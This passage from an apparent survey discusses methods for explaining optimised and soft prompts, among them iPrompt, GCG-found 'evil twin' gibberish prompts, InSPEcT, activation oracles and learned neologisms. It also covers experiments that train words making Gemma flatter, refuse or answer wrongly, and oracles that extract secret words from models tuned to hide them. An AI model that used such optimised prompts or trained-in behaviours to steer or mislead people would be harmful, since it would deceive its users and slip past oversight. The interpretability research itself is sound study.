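The search only works if a true description raises the score. Singh and colleagues checked this by filling the blank in "Return the ___ of the inputs" with right and wrong words for four arithmetic tasks. Only the right word helped the larger models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-3. Small models failed whichever word was used. This is a good reason to suspect that the trade-off in DistilGPT2 partly reflects the model's inability to use a sensible prompt.

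The researchers then ran iPrompt with GPT-J on datasets whose rules they knew. Its top prompt contained a suitable keyword for 60% of the mathematical tasks, 37% of one collection of language tasks and 28% of another. AutoPrompt's did so for 13%, 7% and 8%. When the model was asked once for a description, without any search, the figure was 3% or less. The keyword test is lenient, since "Create a function named 'sum'" counts as correctly describing addition. However, four doctoral students also rated iPrompt's prompts much higher for accuracy and clarity.

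A further experiment separated the contributions of proposing and ranking by having GPT-J write candidates without seeing the data, which was then used only to rank them. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct description always comes top and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.56 to 0.40 for mathematics and from 0.28 to 0.015 for the language tasks. GPT-J can evidently guess "sum" or "square" without the data, and the ranking then picks out the right guess. For the language tasks, GPT-J needed the examples to propose the right description.

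iPrompt can find a rule only if the model can both put the rule into words and follow it when prompted with those words. It did poorly at recovering rules for tasks that GPT-J couldn't do even with the correct prompt. The model probably can't state or follow a regularity that nobody has described yet, so iPrompt is unlikely to discover it.

### Categories in the brain

Singh and colleagues also tried iPrompt on questions without a known answer. One experiment used brain scans of people listening to stories. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a model that predicts its activity from the words of the story, and listed the 15 words that excite it most. The list for the best-predicted voxel included "sheet", "cardboard", "copper", "steel" and "paper". iPrompt had to complete, with a single token, a statement that all the words belong to the same semantic category. It did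 this for 15 orderings of the list so that the answer wouldn't depend on which word came first.

Over the 15 best-predicted voxels, the most frequent categories were material, color, surface, text and fabric. The researchers then had the language model estimate how well each category fitted the word lists of 10,000 voxels, and plotted the results on the surface of the brain. Neighbouring points had much more similar values than they did after shuffling, even though the procedure had treated every voxel separately. The researchers conclude that the brain represents something about these categories, and that iPrompt captured at least part of it.

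The smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring voxels have similar activity, partly because the scanner blurs them together, so their word lists tend to be similar too. Any category scored from those lists would produce a fairly smooth map, whether or not it was the best name for what the voxels respond to. A better test would compare how well "material" and rivals such as "craft supplies" or "things with edges" predict the response to new words. Even if "material" predicted best, the result would directly support a claim about the fitted model, and only indirectly a claim about the brain.

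The experiment on toxic chemicals has a more useful control. iPrompt had to find what separates compounds that are toxic to a given biological target from harmless ones, and 67% of its top prompts mentioned toxicity. When the researchers removed the compounds from the input, the word never came up as a correct answer. So the description came from the data. But the input included the compounds' names, and the model's training text may already have described them.

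### When a good prompt is not a description

The highest-scoring prompts for the arithmetic tasks usually described the task correctly, but this did not hold for sentiment classification. One of iPrompt's prompts for film reviews was "To summarize this review!", which doesn't mention whether the reviewer liked the film. On GPT-3, iPrompt's prompts for that dataset averaged 86.6%, against 75.6% for human-written prompts. Another prompt began ungrammatically with "Describe what it is about this film has caused it".

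On GPT-J, human-written prompts that correctly described the SST-2 task averaged 58.4%, slightly below the 60.9% the model got with no prompt. iPrompt's prompts reached 86.7%, even though they described the task badly or not at all. Singh and colleagues suggest that models of this size are brittle, so that one reasonable wording works and another doesn't.

The two kinds of task probably differ in how much information the prompt has to supply. After "2 5", the right answer could be 7, 10, 25 or −3, depending on the operation, so a prompt that reliably produces 7 has to convey addition somehow. After a film review, with only "positive" and "negative" to choose from, hardly anything is missing. The prompt only needs to get the model to give a verdict, and many different phrases might do that because of how reviews and summaries usually continue on the internet. Such a prompt triggers a pattern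 the model learned in training, so we might learn something from it about the training text, but nothing about the reviews.

A rise in accuracy best supports a description when the model fails both without the prompt and with false descriptions of the same form. The fill-in-the-blank test on arithmetic meets both conditions, but no one has shown that "To summarize this review!" meets either. An easy check would be to replace it with "To shorten this review!" or "To translate this review!" and see whether accuracy drops.

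Another possible check is to try the prompt on a different model, where a true description of the task should still work but a prompt that exploits the first model's quirks should not. iPrompt's mathematical prompts, which were found using GPT-J, do fairly well. They gave GPT-3 an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 76.0% with the correct rule and 28.4% with no prompt. But AutoPrompt's gibberish also raised GPT-3's accuracy to 40.8%, and RLPrompt's incoherent prompts transfer between models too. Transfer is therefore only some evidence that a prompt describes the task.

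### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for nonsense that does the same job as a given sentence. They took a natural prompt $p^{*}$, had the model write 100 responses to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ that makes those responses as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising an estimate of the KL divergence:

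$$d(p^{*}\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^{*}) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the responses. The search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from research on attacking chatbots. GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tests a sample of them, and keeps the single change that lowers the loss most.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a string that begins "Produ bund" and ends "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the responses, its guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. A typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the gibberish string than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. When the search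 started from GPT-4's guess, the result beat that guess on 92 of 100 prompts.

This comparison slightly favors the gibberish prompts, because GPT-4 made one guess while GCG made many attempts. Still, it shows that a close match in output doesn't mean a prompt is readable. A fluent paraphrase that any person would accept can also change the model's output a lot.

The researchers found these prompts, which they call evil twins, using Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but the prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top mark to 75 of the 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself, and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This is less surprising given that these twins all started as readable guesses by GPT-4, and many still contain the crucial words. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "aerate soil" and "ways", along with "két", the Hungarian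 for "two".

Melamed and colleagues found that a twin's effect depends on its gibberish, not just on a few sensible words. When they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word, the replacement generally disrupted the twins more than the natural prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, ran a more detailed test, trying 10,000 replacements for every token instead of a single odd one. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that make a model produce one exact continuation. Their main results come from 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training data are public. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the output. About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that also left the output unchanged. Some were fillers, with hundreds of unrelated substitutes.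 Others were keywords that could be replaced only by closely related tokens, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation, as ordinary text would. This may explain the only part of the RLPrompt samples that makes any sense, which is that some end in "profoundly" or "absolutely", words that a verdict such as "great" or "terrible" easily follows. The 15-token samples don't end that way, so this can't be the full explanation.

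Sometimes the gibberish could be edited like a sentence. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed the model's output from text about the largest city in Arizona to text about the largest city in Canada. The four researchers could also identify the influential tokens with some success, but only after seeing the output. An unreadable prompt can therefore be partly explained by experimenting with it, but not just by reading it.

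Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make a stronger claim for such text. They scrambled short passages about invented entities, then optimised the result until models could translate it back. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, correctly answered 88% of questions about the optimised passages, against 98% for the originals and 61% for passages that were only shuffled and had symbols inserted. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 53%, 95% and 25%, in the same order. The optimised strings therefore hold information that several models can recover. They also keep many of the original words, and the large loss on arithmetic suggests that the relations between words were preserved less well than the words themselves.

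### Same output, different route

A twin that matches a sentence in output might still work differently inside the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested this in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model that they trained on children's stories. They used simple classifiers to distinguish natural prompts from their twins based on a handful of the model's internal values, and the classifiers were highly accurate. The same method could hardly distinguish natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so the twins' strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

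They also converted each layer's activity into a provisional prediction of the next token. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a sentence and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged again sharply in the last few. These models therefore processed the two prompts partly differently but reached roughly the same answer.

A clear English sentence that has nearly the same effect on the output as a gibberish prompt may describe only the behaviour the two share. Such an explanation is enough to predict what the model will do on similar inputs, but not when the prompt will fail, because prompts that work through different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on ordinary inputs and different outputs on unusual ones.

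However, models may process gibberish and natural prompts through mostly the same mechanisms. When Melamed and colleagues switched off the internal values that best distinguished twins from sentences, this didn't impair the twins much more than the sentences. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that deletion and replacement affect natural prompts in much the same way as gibberish.

### Where the readability comes from

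The most recent of these methods states openly what makes a prompt readable. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, start from an answer $a$ and look for a question $q$ that elicits it. The usual search minimises $-\log P(a \mid q)$, so only the answer counts. They minimise this instead:

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

$P(q)$ is the prior probability of the question as a piece of text. Suppose a gibberish string yields the answer with probability 0.9 but has a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰, while a plain question yields it with probability 0.3 and has a prior of 10⁻¹⁵. The usual search picks the gibberish, and the new one picks the question by a huge margin. The perplexity term of Patel and colleagues was a version of the same idea.

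Adding the term isn't enough by itself. GCG with the prior still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. It did much better when it started from a question written by a second model, which the researchers had trained to infer questions from answers. The researchers' own method starts from the same kind of draft, then makes random edits and accepts or rejects each according to the formula. In 371 tests on a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, an AI judge preferred this method's question to those of three rival methods 329 times, but the rivals had started from random tokens.

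The questions the method finds are readable, but they often differ from the original ones. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the method found "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A question about a Formula 1 race became one about the most professional racing driver of the century. Both new questions have the right general subject and get the right name out of the model, but anyone who used them to guess the original questions would guess wrong.

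Many questions have the answer "Roger Federer", and no method could tell which of them somebody had in mind. The same is true of explanations. If many readable prompts produce the behaviour, the prior determines which one is selected, and it gives more weight to text that sounds likely, whether or not that text matches the model's reasoning. Earlier attempts to make evil twins readable are consistent with this. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term, the prompts became more natural but matched the original behaviour less well, and the version without the term won 70% of direct comparisons.

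The same doubts apply to prompts from optimisers such as GEPA and DetPO, which search over wordings. When a prompt in good English raises a benchmark score, some of its instructions may be responsible and others may have no effect, but readers are likely to credit them all. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that they could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages and still get exactly the same continuation from the model. That figure may not carry over to optimised prompts, because the passages were text to continue rather than instructions. But a similar test is easy to run on an optimised prompt. Researchers can delete each instruction in turn, or replace it with its opposite, and run the benchmark again. If the score stays up when "check every figure twice" becomes "don't check the figures", the instruction doesn't explain the gain.

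## Having the model describe its own soft prompt

A soft prompt consists of vectors, not written instructions, so nobody can delete one instruction to see what it was doing. But the frozen model responds to those vectors and can also write English. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used these two facts to develop InSPEcT, a method for getting a model to describe its own soft prompt.

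### Copying the prompt into another run

At each layer, a language model uses the previous layer's vectors to compute one hidden vector for each position in its input. Patching means copying hidden vectors from one run of a model into another. *Patchscopes* (2024), the framework that InSPEcT adapts, gives a simple example. To test whether the hidden vector for a country contains the name of its capital, a researcher replaces X with that vector in "The capital of X is" and lets the model finish the sentence. Changing the surrounding text changes what the researcher can learn from the vector.

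InSPEcT applies this to a soft prompt of *n* vectors in four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the *n* hidden vectors at one layer.
2. Write a second input, the target prompt, which lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam". End it with *n* placeholders, each the letter x.
3. Run the model on the target prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the hidden vectors of the placeholders with the saved ones.
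4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model treats the copied vectors as a task description, it should continue in the same format, with a task and its labels. A 14-vector prompt for classifying film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Unlike the nearest-word reading, this method doesn't assume that each vector has its own meaning.

The result depends heavily on which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go to. Kongsomjit and colleagues re-ran InSPEcT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers. They found no recommended layer pair in the InSPEcT paper or its code, so they tried all 1,024 combinations, most of which produced nonsense. They kept the pair whose descriptions best matched the known labels or task description.

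Choosing the layers this way requires already knowing the answer, which is a problem for anyone inspecting an unfamiliar prompt. They could instead choose the layers in advance using prompts for other tasks. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried this on their own collection of small classification tasks, and the resulting descriptions contained none of the right labels. However, they were testing a rival method and searched with only 50 training tasks to save computing time, so a better search might have helped.

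### How the descriptions scored

Ramati and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and later got similar results with a 70-billion-parameter model. They worked with the same five classification tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. For each task they trained 12 prompts, three each with 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors, and saved copies during training so they could compare partly trained prompts with finished ones. They had the model describe every prompt three times, with different example tasks in the target prompt each time.

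They scored the descriptions in two ways. The class rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so a description of SST-2 that contains "positive" but not "negative" gets 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with the closest of eight to ten reference descriptions, ignoring words such as "the". The best descriptions had a class rate of 1 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8 to 0.9. Both scores generally rose with the prompt's accuracy and length.

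The published curves omit TREC, the task on which the method did worst. Both the prompts and their descriptions were poor on TREC, which fits the trend. In the rerun by Kongsomjit and colleagues, InSPEcT recovered only 16% of TREC's labels.

Ramati and colleagues take the rising scores as a sign that descriptions become more faithful as prompts improve. However, both scores compare the description with the task, not with what the prompt does. The scores may also rise simply because training rewards a prompt for making the model output the label words. Vectors that make "positive" and "negative" more likely after a film review may do the same when copied into another text, whether or not the model treats them as a description of anything.

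The class rate also doesn't penalize extra words. In the version published in 2025, the researchers replaced the example tasks with an empty target prompt to check that the examples weren't supplying the content. With a news-sorting prompt, the model wrote "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports! Politics!" and went on to list fashion, travel and gaming. The output included all four correct labels, so the examples hadn't supplied them. But it also resembles the menu of a news website, so the vectors may have conveyed little more than "news", with the model filling in the rest.

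Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 4. Their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66, which the researchers take as support for using the score. But of the 36 descriptions with ROUGE-1 of at least 0.8, only four received the top rating and half received a 2. A high score therefore doesn't reliably show that a person would find the description accurate, and whether the description is faithful is a further question.

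The film reviews with five classes show how a description can omit something the prompt does. InSPEcT's descriptions often contained only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not recognise the full range from "terrible" to "great". In their analysis of prompts with these three-label descriptions, the model predicted "great" for 55.4% of the great reviews and "good" for 39.8%. It predicted "terrible" for 43.1% of the terrible ones. The prompts do confuse neighbouring classes, as the researchers say, but they also often produce the two missing labels. A developer who relied on the description would wrongly conclude that the model never used them.

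### Looking for shortcuts

In the more important experiment, the model is asked for something that isn't in the task description. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers have known for years that some words in SNLI, such as negations, are associated with particular answers, so a model can guess without comparing the sentences.

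Ramati and colleagues trained ten 14-vector prompts on SNLI from different random starts, saving copies over eight passes through the data. They used a target prompt to ask which features distinguish the labels, then counted three groups of words in the output. The first group, the biased words, contained the five words that earlier research had linked most strongly to each label. The two comparison groups were the ten most common words in the outputs and ten random ones. Compared with the outputs of untrained prompts, the biased words became more frequent from early in training, while both comparison groups became slightly less frequent.

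They then checked whether the prompts that produced these words also made biased predictions. For a word $w$ and the class $c$ it is linked to, they measured

$$\mathrm{bias}(w,c) = \%\,\text{predicted as } c \;-\; \%\,\text{truly } c$$

among the examples that contain $w$. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are really entailments and the model labels 70% of them that way, the bias is 5 points. It was generally positive when biased words appeared in the description, and centred on zero when they didn't. A sign test, which checks whether differences fall on one side more often than chance would allow, gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

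This is much better evidence than a description that merely sounds right, because the predictions come from separate runs on real examples and the result could easily have been the opposite. It is also close to what a developer needs, because it concerns how the model solves the task, which Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator doesn't describe.

The result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests. Ten prompts saved eight times and paired with 15 words give about 1,200 observations, but saved versions of the same prompt resemble each other. Training time alone could also produce the association. As training continues, a prompt may carry more of SNLI's vocabulary and make the model's predictions more biased, even if the model doesn't rely on the particular words in the description. Comparing the ten prompts at the same stage of training would rule this out.

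Even then the result would be a correlation, as Ramati and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a causal analysis in which researchers change a description, turn it back into a soft prompt, and see whether performance changes. They also write that no single description can be fully faithful, partly because the model's output is random, so they look for patterns across many descriptions.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

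A language model's correct description of a vector may come from what the model learned in training rather than from the vector. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this for descriptions of ordinary text in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They distinguish the target, the model whose hidden vectors need explaining, from the describer, which writes the explanation and may be a copy of the target.

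They began with questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate describers, such as which currency a country uses. The describer received the target's hidden vectors for a text, while a control, the same model, received only the text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained describer and the control both averaged 64%, and patching without training averaged 38%. With a Mistral model, the control beat both the trained describer and patching. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a describer reveals anything beyond the input text. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden vectors. Answers based on that reconstruction were about as accurate as the trained describer's in most categories.

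They then trained the target on biographies of invented people, giving it knowledge that the describer lacked. In one version, each person's country, food and hobbies fitted the stereotype suggested by their name, and the trained describer named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. When the attributes were invented too, it scored zero on every question. When the describer was given hidden vectors from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target had learned.

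The reverse experiment gave the invented facts to the describer but not the target. A faithful describer should have failed, since the target had no information about these people. The describer still gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question and method.

Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing, rather than reading the target, would explain part of the 12% to 50%. Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the facts were hard to find in the hidden vectors. In a similar experiment, a simple classifier trained directly on the vectors got only 18% to 38%.

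Part of the objection doesn't apply to soft prompts. A soft prompt has no input text for the describer to reconstruct. InSPEcT also uses the same model in both roles, so the describer and the model being described have the same knowledge. With the same example tasks, one soft prompt leads to a description about news and another to a description about sentiment, so at least some of the content must come from the vectors.

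But a single model can still fill gaps. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) studied patching within one model, using questions whose wording pulls the model towards a habitual answer. It found that this bias makes the answers less faithful. Adjusting the scores of candidate words to counter the bias improved faithfulness by up to 33%.

The SNLI result is open to the same doubt. Researchers published accounts of SNLI's shortcuts in 2018, and LLaMA2's training text may well have included some of them. If the vectors conveyed only "this is a task like SNLI", the model could have produced suspicious words from memory. Comparing trained prompts with random ones doesn't rule this out, because a random prompt wouldn't have indicated the task. Memory alone is a weaker explanation for the link with biased predictions, but it could explain the link when combined with training time, since copies of a prompt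 saved later in training would both identify the task more clearly and be more biased.

### Describers with training

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a reply. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden vectors. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million varied examples, including answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting nearby text. They report that oracles can recover biographical facts and other knowledge that a model learned in fine-tuning, even when the input doesn't contain it. The describers that Li and colleagues tested failed at this kind of task.

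One of their tests used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never been given hidden vectors from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. If the 20 models count equally, an oracle that ignored the vectors and always guessed the same word could be right at most 5% of the time, so prior knowledge can't account for the result. But the oracle was still wrong almost 80% of the time, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether to believe its answer without knowing the secret.

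The oracle's stated confidence is little help with that decision, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found it almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. More training isn't a reliable remedy either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on hidden vectors can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist. An inspector could then read a description that mentions no shortcut and conclude that the soft prompt doesn't use one, when the oracle had only lost the ability to report it.

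The translator of Kongsomjit and colleagues is the closest equivalent for soft prompts, and it outperforms InSPEcT. On the same five datasets, it recovered all the labels for four and 83% of them for TREC. Its mistakes show the model filling gaps. When the labels were gps, lidar, braille, sonar and radar, it produced "model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar". The soft prompt was 93% accurate, so it must have distinguished the real labels fairly well, but "echolocation" is the sort of word a model adds when it has picked up only the general subject.

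Even the translator's successes are hard to interpret. It recovered all five labels, "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", from a prompt with an accuracy of only 41%. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such prompts may contain the right instructions while the model fails to carry them out. That is possible, and it would weaken the link that Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and description quality. But the translator had trained on thousands of tasks whose labels were closely related words, so it could probably guess the other labels after recognising two or three.

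### Separating the prompt from the describer

Li and colleagues recommend testing describers on knowledge that is specific to the target. For soft prompts, a planted shortcut would provide such knowledge. An experimenter could make three versions of the SNLI sentence pairs, inserting the word "purple" mostly into entailment pairs in the first, mostly into contradictions in the second, and equally often into every class in the third. They would then train ten soft prompts on each version and describe them all with the same target prompt and the same pair of layers, chosen beforehand on unrelated tasks.

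The describer has the same prior knowledge in all three groups, and it could not have learned from published accounts of SNLI that "purple" matters. If the descriptions for the two biased versions mention "purple" and link it to the right class each time, that information came from the vectors. If "purple" appears equally often in the descriptions for the version with no shortcut, the vectors convey only that the word occurs in the data.

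The researchers would check whether the model uses the shortcut by inserting "purple" into new sentence pairs and counting how many answers change. Some prompts will probably learn the shortcut better than others. Good descriptions should identify those prompts, even among ten trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

The causal analysis that Ramati and colleagues propose requires turning an edited description back into vectors, which InSPEcT can't do. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of describer, pair one model that turns a hidden vector into text with another that turns the text back into a vector (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Some checkable claims in their descriptions of the input are false, and the rate of these false claims doesn't fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report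 extensions that reduce the number of false claims, but they also found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

With such a pair of models, a researcher could describe the hidden vectors of a biased prompt, delete the sentence about "purple", convert the rest back into vectors, and see whether the bias disappears while the accuracy stays. The researcher would also have to convert the unedited description back as a control, because soft prompts can produce hidden vectors quite unlike those of ordinary text, and the conversion alone might destroy the prompt's effect.

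## Learned new words and the substitution of their descriptions

Researchers can also test a description by giving it to the model as text in place of the learned prompt, without converting it back into vectors. Kongsomjit and colleagues did this with their translations. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) calls this method plug-in evaluation and applies it to the smallest possible soft prompt, a single vector that the model treats as a new word.

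### Teaching a frozen model a new word

A neologism is a newly coined word, such as "doomscrolling". In neologism learning, researchers add one entry to a model's vocabulary and train only that entry's embedding. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), an earlier position paper from the same group, proposed the method. The method is attractive partly because the model's output does not change unless the new word appears in the input.

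Hewitt and colleagues taught seven such words to Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT. To make a word for short answers, they had a stronger model answer 700 questions, three times each, with the instruction "Be as concise as possible". They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a [new word] answer". Gemma never received the original instruction, so training had to fit the word's embedding to whatever the answers had in common.

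Each example also included an answer in Gemma's default style, for contrast. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and write the loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c)$$

$\Delta_c$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the wanted answer, and $\Delta_r$ is the same for the default answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term falls when $\Delta_c$ rises relative to $\Delta_r$. The optimiser could achieve this by making both answers less likely, as long as the default fell further, so the second term rewards making the wanted answer more likely than it was before training.

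### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma about the new words, a method they call self-verbalization. The training data didn't define the words, so a correct answer would mean that the model could describe a pattern it had learned from examples.

Most simply, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and wrote the opening of its reply ("Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ...") to prevent evasive answers. For longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions, such as what responses of this kind are like and what instruction would cause them. They then gave a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, these answers and Gemma's answers to nearly identical questions without the new word, and had it condense them into one instruction.

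In the plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word with a synonym, as in "Give me a precise answer", or used the long instruction. They scored the result as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

where $b$ is the average measurement for Gemma's default answers, $t$ is the average for the training answers, and $x$ is the average with the description in place. For short answers, $b$ was 787 words and $t$ was 90. The synonym "precise" brought the average down to 451 words, which is 336 of the 697 words between them, or 48%. For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10. All the scores come from 100 questions that the researchers had kept out of training.

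| What the word should produce | Learned word | Long description | Most frequent synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
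| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The learned words work well, but the average fell from 92% to 70% when the researchers used a loss that only maximised the probability of the wanted answers.

The average of 83% overstates how well the descriptions match the learned words. Overshooting is as much an error as falling short, but in the average the 127% for wrong answers partly offsets the 32% for "like". If we instead take the absolute difference between the two columns for each concept, the typical mismatch is 18 points, twice the 9-point difference between the averages.

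Similar scores can also reflect large differences in behaviour. Gemma's answers averaged 54 words with the learned word for short answers and 23 words with the long description. The answers with the description were less than half as long, but the scores differ by only five points because the gap is almost 700 words.

### The "lack" answer

The idea of replacing a learned word with its description came from an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. The researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its answer described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and similar words. The researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and, according to their blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, first took this for a negative result.

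The researchers tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer" anyway, and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" produced about 65% of the reduction needed to match them. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma replied, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These descriptions change the model's behaviour as the learned word does, but they look odd or unrelated to people and would therefore mislead them. A developer who read that a prompt meant "lack" would probably expect it to make the model withhold information or fail, and might discard the explanation. This case supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by human ratings, because raters would surely have rejected a word that turned out to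 have a large effect.

"Lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Gemini had never received the learned embedding, so this result concerns the ordinary English word. The effect of "lack" therefore isn't peculiar to Gemma, but the result doesn't establish whether the learned word and "lack" work the same way inside Gemma. Both models come from Google and may share much of their training data.

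It is also debatable how alien the synonym is. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a sparse one, or assume that "lack" was a mistake for "laconic". Hewitt and colleagues note that the two words share no word pieces in the model's vocabulary. This makes it less likely that the model confused them but doesn't rule it out, since language models often cope with misspellings.

The other synonyms for the single-sentence word serve as a rough control. "Give me a record answer" is just as odd, but it left the average at 42.8 sentences, so an out-of-place noun doesn't shorten answers by itself. However, "text" lowered the average to 17.7, almost as far as "lack" did, and few people would find it mysterious that a model gives short replies to a request for "a text answer".

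The blog post also claims that "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does. When the researchers asked Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer, the result didn't have the same terse tone as answers to "lack" or to the learned word. However, the evaluation only counted sentences, and by that measure "lack" is clearly worse, since the tiramisu recipe alone has five sentences. Which description is more accurate therefore depends on whether we judge by sentence count or by tone.

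### Where the descriptions came from

Each embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding. The words for long, short and single-sentence answers started from "accurate", and the other four from "single". Many of the synonyms Gemma gave clearly reflect these starting points. For the short-answer word, it gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the word that produces "like", it gave "solitary", "lone" and "single". For the flattery word, it gave "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", and for the wrong-answer word, it gave "small", "tiny" and "little".

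The model's own description stays close to the starting word, as many nearest-word readings do. This affects how we should interpret the synonym scores. The plain English word "accurate" closes 27% of the gap for short answers without any training, so the 36% for "exact" is weak evidence of what the embedding learned.

The word for long answers is an exception, because its synonyms included "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous", which are correct and not derived from "accurate". Yet "lengthy" closed only 13% of the gap, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter than usual. The most accurate synonyms in the study scored lower than "identical", which closed 57% of the gap for short answers.

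Park and colleagues started their embeddings from "general" and got sensible synonyms that showed no obvious trace of that word. The synonyms for their learned word for answers under 50 words were "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct", and those for their child-friendly word were "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". So a model's description of a learned word doesn't always reflect the starting word. It would be worth training the same word from several starting points and keeping only the parts of the description that stay the same.

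Mistral also described its child-friendly answers with invented words such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were attempts to write the learned word itself. They had not blocked the model from writing that word, as Hewitt and colleagues had with Gemma.

The long descriptions raise a different doubt, because Gemini wrote them and could see more than Gemma's statements about the words. Every question contained the new word, so Gemma usually displayed the behaviour while trying to describe it. When the researchers asked what flattery answers were like, Gemma called them almost robotic and overly formal in one reply, and playful and indirect in two others, none of which describes flattery. But the replies were full of compliments on the user's brilliant curiosity, and Gemini's summary, which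 told the model to begin with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence, closed 100% of the gap.

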